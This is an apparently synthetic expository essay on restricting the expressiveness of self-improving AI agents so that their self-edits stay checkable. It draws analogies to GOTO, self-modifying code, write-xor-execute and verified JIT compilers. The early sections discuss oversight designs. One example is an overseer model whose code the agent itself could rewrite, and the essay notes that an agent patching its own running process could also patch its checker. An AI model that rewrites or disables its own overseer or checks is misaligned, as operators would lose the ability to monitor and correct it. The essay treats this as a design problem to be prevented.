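# Restricting expressiveness to keep self-improving AI systems analyzable

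## Programs that change themselves and what it means to analyze them

A self-improving agent is an AI system that modifies itself and keeps the changes that score better on some test. Most current examples combine a large language model with a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, consisting of its prompts, tools, memory, and the control loop that determines when to call the model and what to do with the answer. The model's behavior comes from its weights, the numerical parameters set by training. An agent that can write software can in principle rewrite any part of the harness or the weights, and someone then has to work out what the rewritten agent will do.

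Programmers faced a smaller version of this problem decades ago. Early programs used the GOTO statement to jump from any line to any other, and some overwrote their own instructions while running. Programmers largely gave up both practices, in good part because programs without them are easier to reason about. Designers of self-improving agents could similarly limit an agent's freedom so that people can check its changes to itself. Whether they should depends on what "freedom" and "check" mean, since each can mean several things.

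In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe an agent they built to edit its own Python codebase. It started with tools for overwriting files and running shell commands, and with an overseer, a language model that by default ran every 30 seconds, checked the agent's work, and could cancel it if the agent had drifted or got stuck. The overseer's code was in the same codebase, so the agent could rewrite that too. After each round they tested the new version on a set of benchmarks, and the best version so far wrote the next one. Over 15 rounds, the score on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with one version scoring 27% right after its predecessor had scored 44%.

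Suppose a person has to approve a new version with an altered control loop. They want to know whether the loop still calls the overseer on every path and whether the new version could send files to a server that the old one never contacted, and no benchmark score can settle either question.

### Testing, static analysis and monitoring

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that it can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. As the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, Dijkstra allowed an exception in the same text for functions with finitely many inputs, since somebody can try them all. This quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. A computer can soon get through the roughly 4.3 billion inputs to a function of one 32-bit number, but a function of two such numbers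 would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second. A coding agent takes a bug report and an entire repository as input, which allows far too many possibilities to test them all.

Static analysis means examining a program's text without running it. A compiler does this when it checks types, and so does a colleague reading a proposed change. The advantage is that one conclusion can cover every run. If a tool establishes that no instruction in a program can open a network connection, it has ruled out connections on all inputs, including those nobody thought to try. But the conclusion holds only if the analyzed text includes all the code that will run. A shell tool like the one Robeyns and colleagues gave their agent breaks that condition, because whatever the agent types into the shell is code that did not exist at the time of the analysis.

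Run-time monitoring uses a second program to watch the first as it runs and intervene, so the monitor doesn't need to predict anything. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes which policies this method can enforce. A monitor that can only watch and halt a program is limited to safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. For example, it can stop an agent that is about to delete a file outside its own folder, but it can't guarantee that the agent eventually finishes its task, because however long the agent has run, it might still finish later. A monitor that can also suppress or insert actions can enforce somewhat more. In either case, monitoring protects only the current run, and operators discover that a version is bad when it tries to break a rule.

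Analyzability is how far a person or a tool can establish what a program will do without running it on every input. It depends heavily on the question. A reader might need ten minutes to check whether a control loop still calls the overseer, but hardly anyone could tell from an agent's source whether it now writes better patches. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that chooses changes to itself by inspecting code and never by benchmark results. They concede that inspection gives information about the implementation but does not establish how well the agent will perform. Even so, their agent's score on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 86.7% and 88.3% for two rivals that used task scores to guide their changes.

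### Three senses of expressiveness

Expressiveness is the range of programs, or of changes to a program, that an author can write in a language or under a set of rules. The word has at least three meanings, and confusing them makes it easy to misjudge proposals to restrict expressiveness.

One measure of expressiveness is computability, or which functions a program in the language can compute. Most general-purpose languages, including Python, C and Haskell, are equal by this measure because they are Turing-complete, meaning that they can express any computation, including ones that never stop. Regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, can express much less. In *The Rule of Least Power*, a short finding for the World Wide Web Consortium, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) identified a drawback of Turing-complete languages, which is that typically nobody can determine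 what a program will do without running it. In their example, if a site publishes weather data in a simple declarative format, any other program can tabulate or average it. If the site wraps the same data in a Java applet, a search engine may be unable to tell that the page concerns weather.

"Typically" matters in that claim because many individual programs in powerful languages are easy to understand. Anyone can see what a program consisting of `print "2+2"` will do, in any language. The limit, which Rice's theorem makes exact, applies to methods that are supposed to work on every program. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn recommend the least powerful language that suits the job, but caution that a language too weak for the job drives people to clumsy workarounds, which are also hard to follow.

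Expressiveness can also mean convenience, or how easily an author can write a given function. Two languages may compute the same functions but differ enormously in convenience. The GOTO debate was about convenience, since loops and conditionals can compute whatever jumps can. Convenience is also linked to analyzability, even between languages that compute the same functions. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn observe that programs in functional languages such as Haskell may be easier to analyze than their equivalents in C or Java, although all these languages have the same theoretical power. A restriction of this sort can require authors to change some habits without reducing the set of functions they can write.

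Programs also differ in reach, meaning the effects they can have on the world. A Turing-complete program with no access to files, network or screen can compute anything computable, but it affects little beyond the time and electricity it uses. A one-line shell command can erase a directory with almost no computation. People who worry about what a rewritten agent might do are often worried about its reach, and a rule can limit reach without limiting what the agent can compute.

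### Checkers that reject good programs

A checker is a program that accepts or rejects another program, or a change to it, before it runs. A checker is sound if it never accepts an unsafe program. It is conservative if it is sound and also rejects some safe ones. Every Java compiler contains a small example. Java requires a program to give a local variable a value before using it, and the compiler has to enforce this on code such as the following:

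```
int k;
int n = 5;
if (n > 2)
    k = 3;
System.out.println(k);
```

Since 5 is greater than 2, `k` always receives the value 3, and the program would print 3. The compiler must still reject it. Oracle's language specification requires an assignment to `k` on every possible path to its use, and compilers must ignore the values of ordinary variables when they trace those paths. The compiler therefore includes a path on which `n > 2` is false, finds no assignment to `k` there, and reports an error.

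A more sophisticated compiler could easily track that `n` is 5. But other programmers would compute `n` with longer calculations, and eventually someone would use one that no tool can analyze. Whatever rule the designers choose, it will reject some safe programs. Java's designers chose a simple rule, which at least means that every compiler accepts the same programs and programmers can learn to predict which ones.

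The programmer can fix this by adding the word `final`. Writing `final int n = 5` forbids any later change to `n`, so the condition counts as a constant and the compiler accepts the program. The programmer loses the ability to change `n`, which these five lines never used, and the compiler can now analyze them.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a checker that rejects every program is sound. A useful checker rejects few of the programs that people want to write and leaves them an easy way to rewrite the rest. Throughout, "safe" means only that a program satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of the property the program is supposed to have. Java's rule about variables is a very small specification, and even a program that wipes the disk can satisfy it.

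The literature uses the word "sound" inconsistently. The coding guidelines from SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, apply it to a tool that raises no false alarms, which is close to the reverse of the definition above. Smaragdakis (2016) noted in a conference talk that the meaning reverses between static and dynamic analysis. The talk also pointed out that an analysis sound for a restricted model of a language is typically unsound for the full language. Many agent harnesses are Python programs, and Python lets a program replace its own functions while running or execute a string of text it has just built. A tool that assumes neither will happen can be sound for a restricted version of Python without being sound for the full language.

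### What an agent can change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent's configuration as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness, consisting of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides the same configuration into model, context, tools and architecture. For checking changes, four targets are enough: code, prompts together with memory, tools, and weights.

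A self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to the code, text or parameters that determine its own later behavior. The model is what Ren and colleagues call a "stateless inference engine", which carries nothing over from one call to the next. A note that the agent saves to a memory file and reads back the next week counts as a self-modification, but plans and partial results that disappear when a task ends do not.

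For analyzing a change, the four targets differ in what interprets them. The Python interpreter runs the code of the control loop. The agent normally doesn't change the interpreter, and the interpreter's rules are public, so a reviewer can work out what a line of code does. Tools are also mostly code run by the same interpreter. But each tool also has a written description that the model uses to choose which tool to call, so editing the description can change the agent's behavior even if the code stays the same.

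The model itself interprets prompts and memory. As long as its weights stay frozen, this interpreter is also fixed, but there is no specification of how it will act on a given text. A checker can confirm that a prompt still contains an instruction never to delete user files, but this does not prove that the agent will never delete them.

Weights are hard to analyze even though the program that reads them is short, fixed and exactly specified, consisting mostly of multiplication and addition. There are billions of weights, and no single one corresponds to a behavior in the way that a line of code often does. Changing the weights also changes the model that reads every prompt and stored memory, so what operators had learned about how the agent responds to its instructions may no longer hold.

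*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that an agent's abilities can change even when its weights are frozen ("scaffold" is another word for the harness). In its example, an agent writes a script that isolates tests and reuses it in later rounds, which lets it check patches it could not check before, with the same model. The paper objects that current safety frameworks schedule reassessments around training, so a harness that the agent rewrites between two assessments goes unexamined. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also hypothesize that such rewrites keep extending what a frozen model can do. They designed an experiment to test this, with the model fixed and only the harness varying, but did not run it. The weaker claim, that an agent can improve without any change to its weights, is hard to dispute, since the agent that Robeyns and colleagues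 built roughly tripled its score on the bug-fixing sample this way.

### Patching a running program or writing its successor

An agent can apply a change to itself in two ways, one of which is to edit the program while it is running. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. Its agent reads its own functions from the memory of the running Python process and overwrites them there, a technique called monkey patching. The main function calls itself to start each further round, so new logic takes effect without a restart.

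Alternatively, a program can write its successor. In the system from Robeyns and colleagues, one version produces the files of the next, which then starts as a fresh program. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an experiment with an even sharper boundary between sessions, although there the agent improves a separate problem-solving program and its own notes and tools. Each session begins from the last version the agent committed, or formally saved. The agent remembers nothing else from earlier sessions, and uncommitted work is lost. The model, the surrounding framework and the fixed part of the instructions stay the same for the whole run.

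This difference matters a great deal for analysis. When an agent writes a successor, the complete new version exists as text before any of it runs, so a checker can read it and reject it. In the evaluation-free agent from Ren and colleagues, scripts confirm at this stage that the new version compiles, keeps the required interfaces and stays within the permitted scope of changes, then briefly run its main loop. If any check fails, the parent keeps running. These checks establish that the successor works as a program, but very little about what it will do. Even so, performance collapsed when the experimenters removed the validity filter.

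Live patching has no such moment unless somebody builds one in. The files on disk stop matching the code in memory, and the new functions have to work with data left by the old ones, which may not be in the form they require. If the checker runs in the same process, the agent may be able to patch the checker.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) suggested that if most of a system's source code changes from one generation to the next, it becomes unclear what "self" refers to, and one may as well say that the system is building a different system to pursue the same goals. This description fits the successor case well, and it helps a reviewer because deciding whether to run an unfamiliar program is a familiar problem. The reviewer would have to establish separately that the new system pursues the same goals.

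Replacement alone does not keep the boundary intact either. A successor that has passed inspection may still have a shell, or a function that executes text the model has just produced, and it can then run new, unreviewed code in the middle of a task. A rule that only reviewed versions may run therefore also has to limit the code those versions can generate and execute.

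## GOTO: what structured programming gave up and gained

Processors have an instruction for jumping to another place in a program, and early high-level languages, which stayed close to the processor, offered the same thing as GOTO. Jumps also suited punch cards, according to *Go To Statement Considered Harmful*, a chapter of an Aalto University programming course. To repair a faulty passage, a programmer could replace one card with a jump to new cards at the end of the deck, the last of which jumped back. As Leroy (2024) shows in *The birth of control structures*, the first Fortran even let a program store a label in a variable and jump to whatever the variable held, so a reader could not tell from that line alone where the program would go next.

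In March 1968, *Communications of the ACM* printed a letter from Dijkstra that called for removing GOTO from every language above machine code. Dijkstra had titled it "A Case against the GO TO Statement". According to Coding Horror's *I'd Consider That Harmful, Too*, the editor, Niklaus Wirth, changed the title to the more inflammatory "Go To Statement Considered Harmful".

### Coordinates for a running program

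Dijkstra, in *A Case against the GO TO Statement*, starts from the claim that people are good at grasping fixed relations and bad at picturing processes that unfold in time. A programmer writes a fixed text, but the process it sets going is what has to be right. Dijkstra therefore wanted the text and the process to correspond as simply as possible.

Suppose a program stops at an arbitrary moment and you want to run it again to exactly that point. If the program is a plain list of statements, with or without conditionals, you only need to record one pointer to a place in the text. Once there are procedures, you need a pointer for each call in progress, because several parts of the program may call the same procedure. Programmers now call this list of pointers the call stack. For each loop, you also need the number of the current repetition. Together these values are coordinates that show how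 far the process has got, and the programmer doesn't have to invent or maintain them.

A reader needs the coordinates because the meaning of a variable depends on them. In Dijkstra's example, a program counts people entering an empty room by adding one to `n` whenever somebody comes in. After a person enters and before the program adds one, `n` is one too low. To reason about the program, a reader has to be able to identify the points at which `n` is correct. Unrestricted jumps make it very hard to find coordinates that describe those points. Numbering every step since the program started would still identify each moment uniquely, but it would be hopeless to work out the step numbers at which `n` is one too low.

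This BASIC program adds the numbers from 1 to 10:

```
10 LET T = 0
20 LET I = 1
30 LET T = T + I
40 LET I = I + 1
50 IF I <= 10 THEN GOTO 30
60 PRINT T
```

In Python, a programmer would write it with a loop:

```
total = 0
for i in range(1, 11):
    total = total + i
print(total)
```

A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time execution reaches a particular point in a loop. At the start of each pass through the Python loop, `total` is the sum of the positive integers less than `i`. This holds on the first pass, when `total` is 0 and there is nothing to sum. Each pass adds `i` and then moves to the next number, so it also holds on the next pass. The last pass adds 10, and the program prints 55. This reasoning covers every pass and uses only the four lines of the program.

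The same invariant should hold at line 30 of the BASIC program, but if those six lines are part of a larger program, the reader can't establish it from them alone. As the Aalto chapter points out, a GOTO anywhere else could land in the middle of the loop. For instance, a jump to line 40 can increase `I` without line 30 having added it to `T`. The reader has to search the whole program for such jumps before trusting the invariant. Python makes this search unnecessary because it has no statement for jumping into the middle of a loop. Algol, the 1960 language that popularized structured control, had GOTO but did not allow a jump into a block of code from outside, as Leroy explains.

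### Doing without jumps

In 1966 Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved that a programmer can write any program using only sequence (one statement after another), choice (if-then-else) and repetition (while loops). Giving up GOTO therefore costs only convenience. A mechanical translation makes it easy to see why. Add a variable that holds the number of the next line, then put the whole program inside one loop that looks this number up:

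```
line = 10
while line < 70:
    if line == 10:   T = 0;      line = 20
    elif line == 20: I = 1;      line = 30
    elif line == 30: T = T + I;  line = 40
    elif line == 40: I = I + 1;  line = 50
    elif line == 50: line = 30 if I <= 10 else 60
    elif line == 60: print(T);   line = 70
```

Removing GOTO can require an extra variable. Programmers can sometimes avoid the variable by copying code, a method Knuth and Floyd (1970) tried in *Notes on Avoiding "GO TO" Statements*.

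This version contains no GOTO, yet it is harder to read than the BASIC program because every assignment to `line` acts as a jump. Its loop count is just the number of steps since the program started, which is the coordinate Dijkstra had dismissed as useless. Dijkstra knew about the theorem and advised against mechanical translation because nobody should expect the result to be clearer than the original. Banning the keyword does little by itself. Programs become easier to follow when programmers write loops and conditionals that match what they are trying to do.

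### Knuth's search and Rubin's matrix

Donald Knuth replied at length in 1974 with "Structured Programming with go to Statements". One example counts how often each key occurs in some data. The program looks the key up in a table and adds it if it isn't there. In C, with different names, it looks roughly like this:

```
    slot = hash(key);
    while (table[slot] != key) {
        if (table[slot] == EMPTY) goto missing;
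        slot = (slot == 0) ? size - 1 : slot - 1;
    }
    goto present;
missing:
    table[slot] = key;
    count[slot] = 0;
present:
    count[slot] = count[slot] + 1;
```

The search can end in two ways, and the program has to do something different after each. A plain while loop has only one exit. Without GOTO, the programmer has to set a flag or test again after the loop to find out why it ended, which makes the code longer and can make it slower. Knuth cared about the speed. In a passage quoted in the reading notes *Premature optimisation* (2019), he observed that established engineering disciplines never treat an easily obtained 12% improvement as marginal, and he didn't want to limit himself to tools that prevented such gains. Knuth's article also warns that premature optimization is the root of all evil, but he thought small efficiencies were worth pursuing in perhaps 3% of cases.

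The argument that GOTO makes programs faster has weakened over time. Somebody challenged the programmer Henry Spencer to rewrite Knuth's examples without GOTO and without loss of speed. In *Put your code where your mouth is*, Spencer (1988) replied that with a modern compiler the obvious version was usually just as fast, and added that Knuth's search never ends if the table is full. Another post, *Put your code...*, moved the two lines under `missing` into the loop and followed them with `break`, which exits the loop immediately. On a VAX computer, this was faster than any of Knuth's versions with GOTO. Structured code helps compilers much as it helps readers, because it shows where a loop begins and ends without the need to reconstruct the possible jumps first.

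Knuth's point about clarity holds up better, because the rewritten search needs `break`, which a language with only plain while loops lacks. Knuth also discussed new syntax for loops with several exits, as the MATLAB blog post *Knuth on go to* (Steve, 2009) describes.

In 1987 Frank Rubin attacked the ban on GOTO in a letter titled "'GOTO Considered Harmful' Considered Harmful". *The Great CACM GOTO Argument* (McCann, 2017) reprints it with the replies. Rubin had asked 13 expert programmers to write a program that prints the number of the first all-zero row in a matrix. The three who regularly used GOTO wrote nearly identical seven-line programs. Of the ten who normally avoided it, eight wrote 13 or 14 lines with a flag, and the other two wrote programs that were incorrect or far more complex. The GOTO users also finished sooner.

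This is weak evidence, since the programmers chose their own style and Rubin chose the problem, which calls for an early exit from a nested loop. Standard Pascal, which Rubin used for comparison, had no good way to write such an exit. Chuck Musciano responded with a short C version that used `break` twice. He called these GOTO statements with restricted semantics, so that a reader can easily tell where they lead. Lee Starr wrote a single loop over row `r` and column `c` and stated its invariant: no earlier row is all zeros, and row `r` contains only zeros before column `c`.

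Dijkstra found that one of the GOTO-free programs Rubin had printed missed the all-zero row if it came last. Rubin admitted the error but pointed out that many people had written in about the letter without noticing it, which cast doubt on the idea that such programs were easier to debug.

### Where the jumps went

GOTO survived Dijkstra's letter, though popular accounts often say the letter killed it. Leroy lists Pascal, Ada, C, C++, C#, Perl and Go among the languages that combine it with structured control. Modula-2, Eiffel, Python and Java left it out, but they arrived between 1980 and 1995, long after the letter. Dijkstra was also less absolute than the letter's new title suggested. He allowed for constructs beyond the ones he discussed, provided they preserved the coordinates. In *An Empirical Study of Goto in C Code from GitHub Repositories* (2015), Nagappan, Robbes and colleagues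 repeat a remark by Dijkstra, previously quoted by Knuth, that he had an uncomfortable feeling that others were "making a religion out of it".

Language designers mostly turned the useful jumps into named constructs. Wulf had argued in *A Case Against the GOTO* that the good uses fall into a few cases, each of which a specific construct could handle.

| What programmers used GOTO for | Later construct | Where execution continues |
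|---|---|---|
| Leaving a loop | `break` | Just after the loop |
| Skipping to the next repetition | `continue` | The next pass of the same loop |
| Leaving several nested loops | Java's `break` with a label | Just after the labelled loop |
| Leaving a procedure early | `return` | Just after the call |
| Dealing with an error | Exceptions | The nearest suitable handler |

A reader can find the destination of the first three from how the loops are nested, and the call stack determines the destination of `return`. None of them can jump into the middle of a loop. An exception's handler, however, may be in any procedure up the chain of calls, so the line that raises the exception doesn't show where execution will continue. Designers accepted this partial loss of analyzability for convenience.

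Some tools still enforce the restriction. A SonarSource code-checking rule for C, based on the MISRA coding standard, flags every `goto`. WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers run, allows only structured jumps.

### Evidence about errors

C has `break` and `return` but no exceptions, so C code is a good place to see what programmers still use GOTO for. Nagappan and colleagues collected about 2.15 million C files from 11,627 GitHub projects and found at least one `goto` in about 11% of the files. They randomly sampled 384 of the files containing `goto`, picked one function from each, and classified the jumps by hand.

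Error handling was the most common use of `goto`, appearing in 80% of the functions, and 40% used it to release memory or otherwise clean up before returning. Many did both. About 10% used it to leave a loop and 9% to build a loop by hand. Only 6% had what the researchers called spaghetti code, in which one jump leads to code containing another. Each figure has a margin of error of five percentage points. The jumps went forward in about 90% of the functions. In one common arrangement, a function acquires several resources in turn and ends with a series of cleanup labels in reverse order. If a step fails, the function jumps to the label that undoes only the completed steps. The researchers thought this might be simpler than the equivalent with exceptions.

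They then checked whether `goto` caused harm by examining bug fixes for six large projects, including the image editor GIMP and the database PostgreSQL, from the 180 days after a release. In four projects, no fix removed or changed a `goto`. In the other two, about a dozen did, but the researchers read those changes and found that the `goto` had never caused the bug. They concluded that `goto` "does not appear to be harmful in practice".

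That conclusion applies to the careful, mostly forward jumps within a single function that C programmers write today. We can infer little from it about the programs Dijkstra was complaining about. The researchers also couldn't tell whether programmers were careful because of Dijkstra's letter, and had no evidence that programmers had used `goto` differently before it.

There is very little evidence that restricting GOTO reduced errors. Dijkstra said he had noticed that worse programmers used more GOTO statements, but he gave no data, and the pattern might only mean that bad programmers liked GOTO. Rubin complained in 1987 that he had never seen a study showing that GOTO was harmful, and called for a disciplined one. Nearly three decades later, Nagappan and colleagues believed their study was the first to bring empirical evidence to the debate, but it didn't compare error rates before and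 after programmers gave up unrestricted jumps. The case for the restriction still rests mainly on Dijkstra's reasoning about what a reader can work out from a program's text.

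## Self-modifying code: how it was replaced and where it survives

Self-modifying code changes its own instructions while it runs. Most programmers now regard this as bad practice, but it was the usual way to write a loop on the first stored-program computers. Those machines stored instructions and data as numbers in the same memory, so a program could do arithmetic on an instruction as easily as on data.

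Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014), trace self-modifying code to the 1945 plan for the EDVAC computer, circulated under John von Neumann's name. The plan had no conditional jump and no way to fetch a number from a calculated address. A program could get the effect of both by overwriting the address inside one of its own instructions.

### Summing three numbers

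Suppose memory locations 100, 101 and 102 hold the numbers 7, 4 and 9, and a program has to add them up. The machine does its arithmetic in a single register, the accumulator. The instruction `ADD 100` adds the contents of location 100 to the accumulator, and it can only ever refer to location 100. Writing three ADD instructions would work here but would be hopeless for a thousand numbers. So the program has one ADD instruction for the data, on line 11, and keeps changing it:

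```
10  LOAD    200    fetch the total so far
11  ADD     100    add the next number
12  STORE   200    save the new total
13  LOAD    11     fetch line 11 as if it were a number
14  ADD     201    add 1 to it
15  STORE   11     put it back
16  SUB     202    compare it with ADD 103
17  JUMPNEG 10     if it is smaller, go round again
18  STOP
```

Location 200 holds the total, which starts at 0. Location 201 holds the number 1, and location 202 holds a copy of the instruction `ADD 103`. The address occupies the last digits of an instruction, so adding 1 to `ADD 100` gives `ADD 101`.

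| Pass | Line 11 when it runs | Total after the pass | Line 11 after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ADD 100` | 7 | `ADD 101` |
| 2 | `ADD 101` | 11 | `ADD 102` |
| 3 | `ADD 102` | 20 | `ADD 103` |

On the third pass the subtraction gives 0, so the program doesn't jump back, and it stops with the right answer.

IET's *Programming the EDSAC* (2022) lists a similar loop for EDSAC, a Cambridge computer that ran its first programs in 1949. The loop adds 2 to the instruction on each pass. The lowest binary digit of an EDSAC instruction marks the length of the number to fetch, so adding 2 increases the address by one.

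Von Neumann's plan limited how a program could modify itself. One bit in each word of memory marked the word as an instruction or as data, and writing to an instruction could change only the address it referred to. A program could therefore turn `ADD 100` into `ADD 101` but never into a jump. Haigh and colleagues note that later designs, including the one from von Neumann's group in Princeton, dropped this limit.

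### The index register

In 1949, engineers at Manchester University found a better way to step through data. Williams and Kilburn (1951), who led the work, describe an extra storage tube with two lines, each holding a number. A digit in every instruction selected one of the lines, and the machine added that line's number to the instruction just before carrying it out. One line normally held zero, so instructions that selected it ran as written. The addition changed only a temporary copy, so instructions could be "modified in their effect without being modified in their stored form".

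According to Lavington (1978), in *The Manchester Mark I and Atlas*, the designers first thought of these lines as a help in moving blocks of program between the fast memory and a slower magnetic drum. They soon realized that the lines could adjust addresses for any purpose. Programmers now call such a line an index register. With an index register called X, the summing program becomes:

```
10  CLEAR          set the accumulator to 0
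11  SETX   0       set X to 0
12  ADD    100+X   add the number at address 100 + X
13  INCX           add 1 to X
14  JUMPX  3, 12   if X is less than 3, go to line 12
15  STOP
```

No line of this program writes to another line. Its loop invariant is simple: whenever the machine reaches line 12, the accumulator holds the sum of the first X numbers. The older program's invariant has to refer to the current contents of line 11.

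Programmers gave up very little in return. Williams and Kilburn report that on the next version of the machine, which could also count with these lines, every counting loop became four instructions shorter. The old method still worked, but they considered it inconvenient and wasteful of time and storage. Haigh and colleagues likewise conclude that index registers and conditional jumps made programs smaller, faster, and easier to write and debug. Programmers therefore had good reason to switch even if they never thought about analyzability, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the change. Avoiding GOTO, by contrast, sometimes made a program longer or slower.

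Programs had also rewritten their own jumps to return from a subroutine to the line that had called it. Later machines had instructions that save the return address as data. Engineers converted the ENIAC, an older computer, to the new style of programming in early 1948. Its program sat in read-only memory and so could not rewrite itself, but it could still jump conditionally, read data from calculated addresses and call one subroutine from several places.

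### What breaks when instructions change

In the first summing program, line 11 reads `ADD 100`, which is correct for only one pass in three, but a reader can see that line 15 changes it. If a program writes to a calculated address, the reader has to work out every value that address could take before trusting any line. An unrestricted GOTO requires the same search, except that here the lines may also have changed by the time execution reaches them.

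The first program also can't run twice. It leaves line 11 as `ADD 103`, so a second run would start at the wrong location even if somebody reset the total. Nor can two users share one copy in memory. If the second user starts while the first is halfway through, each run will change instructions the other is using. A procedure that calls itself has the same problem.

Newer hardware added problems, several of which *The Lost Art of Assembly Programming* (2024) describes. Processors keep copies of recently used instructions in a small, fast memory called a cache. A program that changes an instruction in main memory may leave the old copy in the cache, and the processor then runs the old version. Some programs that worked on Motorola's 68000 processor failed on its successor, the 68020, for this reason. A processor may also have fetched the next instruction before the program changes it. A program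 in read-only memory can't change itself.

How much self-modification hinders analysis depends on what the program can change. The same article considers decompilers, which translate machine code back into something readable. No decompiler can handle every self-modifying program. But if a program changes only a number or an address inside an instruction, the decompiler can treat that part as an ordinary variable stored in the code. Line 11 becomes "add the number at address `a`", where `a` starts at 100. Von Neumann's rule that writes to instructions could change only addresses would have kept every program in this easier class.

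### Write-xor-execute

Operating systems divide memory into pages, and the processor checks a page's permissions before reading, writing or executing its contents. Under write-xor-execute ("xor" is short for "exclusive or"), a page can be writable or executable but never both. The operating system OpenBSD introduced the rule in 2003, and other major systems have adopted versions of it.

Write-xor-execute is meant to stop attackers from running their own instructions. Suppose a server sets aside 200 bytes for a name but doesn't check the length of what arrives. An attacker sends a longer message, which overwrites the address to which the current procedure should return. The new address points into the message, so the processor starts executing the message as code. Under write-xor-execute, the processor won't execute the message because it is on a writable page, and the operating system normally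 shuts the program down.

Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of code that the program already contained, which the rule does not prevent. A program may also be able to ask the operating system to make a writable page executable, so stricter versions of the rule forbid that. Under those versions, if the program loads no more code from disk, only the machine instructions that a tool examines in advance can run.

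Write-xor-execute covers only machine code. To the processor, a Python function is data that the Python interpreter reads, so Gödel Agent overwrites its own Python functions in memory without violating the rule. Restraining it would require a comparable rule about the agent's own permissions, such as letting it write code or run code but not both.

### Just-in-time compilers and other survivors

Some software still has to write instructions and then run them. A loader copies a program into memory so that it can start, and an operating system constantly replaces one program's code with another's. Haigh and colleagues describe such systems software as the main practical use of code modification, and note that nobody had a concept of it in 1945. The Linux kernel also patches its own instructions at startup to suit the processor it finds. People who write viruses and copy protection use self-modification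 to make their programs hard to analyze.

Self-modifying code survives most widely in just-in-time (JIT) compilers. An interpreter is slow partly because it must work out what each instruction means every time it reaches it. A JIT compiler translates instructions into machine code while the program runs, and the processor then executes the translation directly. *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (Myreen, 2010) traces the idea to 1960 and notes that languages such as Java and C# depend on JIT compilation for competitive speed. Web browsers use JIT compilers for JavaScript.

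A JIT compiler needs special permission under write-xor-execute. It can request a memory page that is both writable and executable, or write its code to an ordinary page and then request that the operating system make that page executable and no longer writable. In either case, the compiler generates the machine instructions by its own rules, so the author of a web page can't choose them. If the compiler translates correctly, people can work out what a script will do by analyzing the script, without examining the machine code.

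This makes the compiler part of the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Browser JIT compilers are large and optimize code in complicated ways, and attackers have repeatedly exploited mistakes in those optimizations.

### Proving self-modifying programs correct

Hoare logic is a standard method for proving that programs are correct. It uses statements of the form {P} C {Q}, which mean that if P is true before the code C runs, Q will be true afterwards. Usually C is fixed text, and P and Q describe only the data, so the logic cannot express that C has changed.

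In "Certified Self-Modifying Code" (2007), Cai, Shao and Vaynberg extended a logic of this kind to programs whose code changes. As Myreen describes their method, several blocks of code can be assigned to the same addresses, and a proof must show that the right block is in memory when execution reaches it. The three researchers formalized the logic in Coq, a tool that checks proofs mechanically, and verified many small programs for two types of processor. Some of the programs generated code as they ran, but none was a full JIT compiler. The proofs guarantee that a program's result is correct if it finishes, but not that it will finish. In Myreen's judgment, applying such a logic directly works for small examples but takes a lot of work for larger ones.

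Myreen treated code as data that is safe to execute. P and Q can then include which instructions are in memory, along with the values of variables. For line 15 of the summing program on its first pass, P would include "line 11 holds `ADD 100` and the accumulator holds `ADD 101`", and Q would include "line 11 holds `ADD 101`".

Myreen used this logic to verify two JIT compilers for a language of eight instructions: push, pop, swap, subtract, three kinds of jump, and stop. The simpler compiler translates the whole program and then runs the result. It always translates each kind of instruction into the same few bytes, except for any number the instruction contains or, in a jump, the destination.

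The other compiler translates code only when the program needs it, and it does modify itself. At first, each jump in the generated code calls the compiler. The compiler translates the instructions at the destination, if it hasn't already, and then overwrites the call with a direct jump to them. The machine code therefore depends on which branches the program has taken on a particular input, so nobody could write it all down in advance. The proof works because every jump is always either a call to the compiler or a direct jump to a correct translation, however often the code changes.

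The final theorem covers any program in the small language that runs to its stop instruction. Given enough memory, the program's machine code will also finish and leave the values on the stack that the language's definition requires. This result is stronger than the one in the 2007 work, and it accounts for out-of-date instruction caches, which the earlier logic left out.

The proofs and supporting tools came to 12,670 lines, of which Myreen reused 8,182 from earlier projects. The compiler that translates the whole program before running it took 1,231 new lines, and the self-modifying one took 2,550. Judging by line counts, which are a crude measure, even carefully limited self-modification seems to have roughly doubled the work specific to the compiler.

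Neither compiler optimizes the programs it translates. In one small test, computing a greatest common divisor, the generated code and a C program both took about 0.13 seconds, though Myreen admitted that C would have been much faster if the input had been written less carefully. The theorem also depends on a model of the processor. Myreen and colleagues had tested the model extensively against real hardware, but Intel's manual was vague about when a processor detects changed instructions, so Myreen had to assume that one particular type of jump was enough to make it do so. The generated code also occupies memory that is both writable and executable, so the compilers would need an exemption from write-xor-execute.

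Progress since then has been modest. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026), a student research project, still reports "few ways" to prove such programs safe. It extends an existing tool for analyzing machine code, verifies a toy program in detail and sketches a proof for a hot patcher, which updates software while it runs.

### Replacement first, prohibition later

More than fifty years passed between the Manchester index register and OpenBSD's write-xor-execute rule. Operating systems began to forbid self-modification long after ordinary programs had stopped needing it. Most programmers never noticed the rule, and the few programs that still wrote their own machine code could request an exemption.

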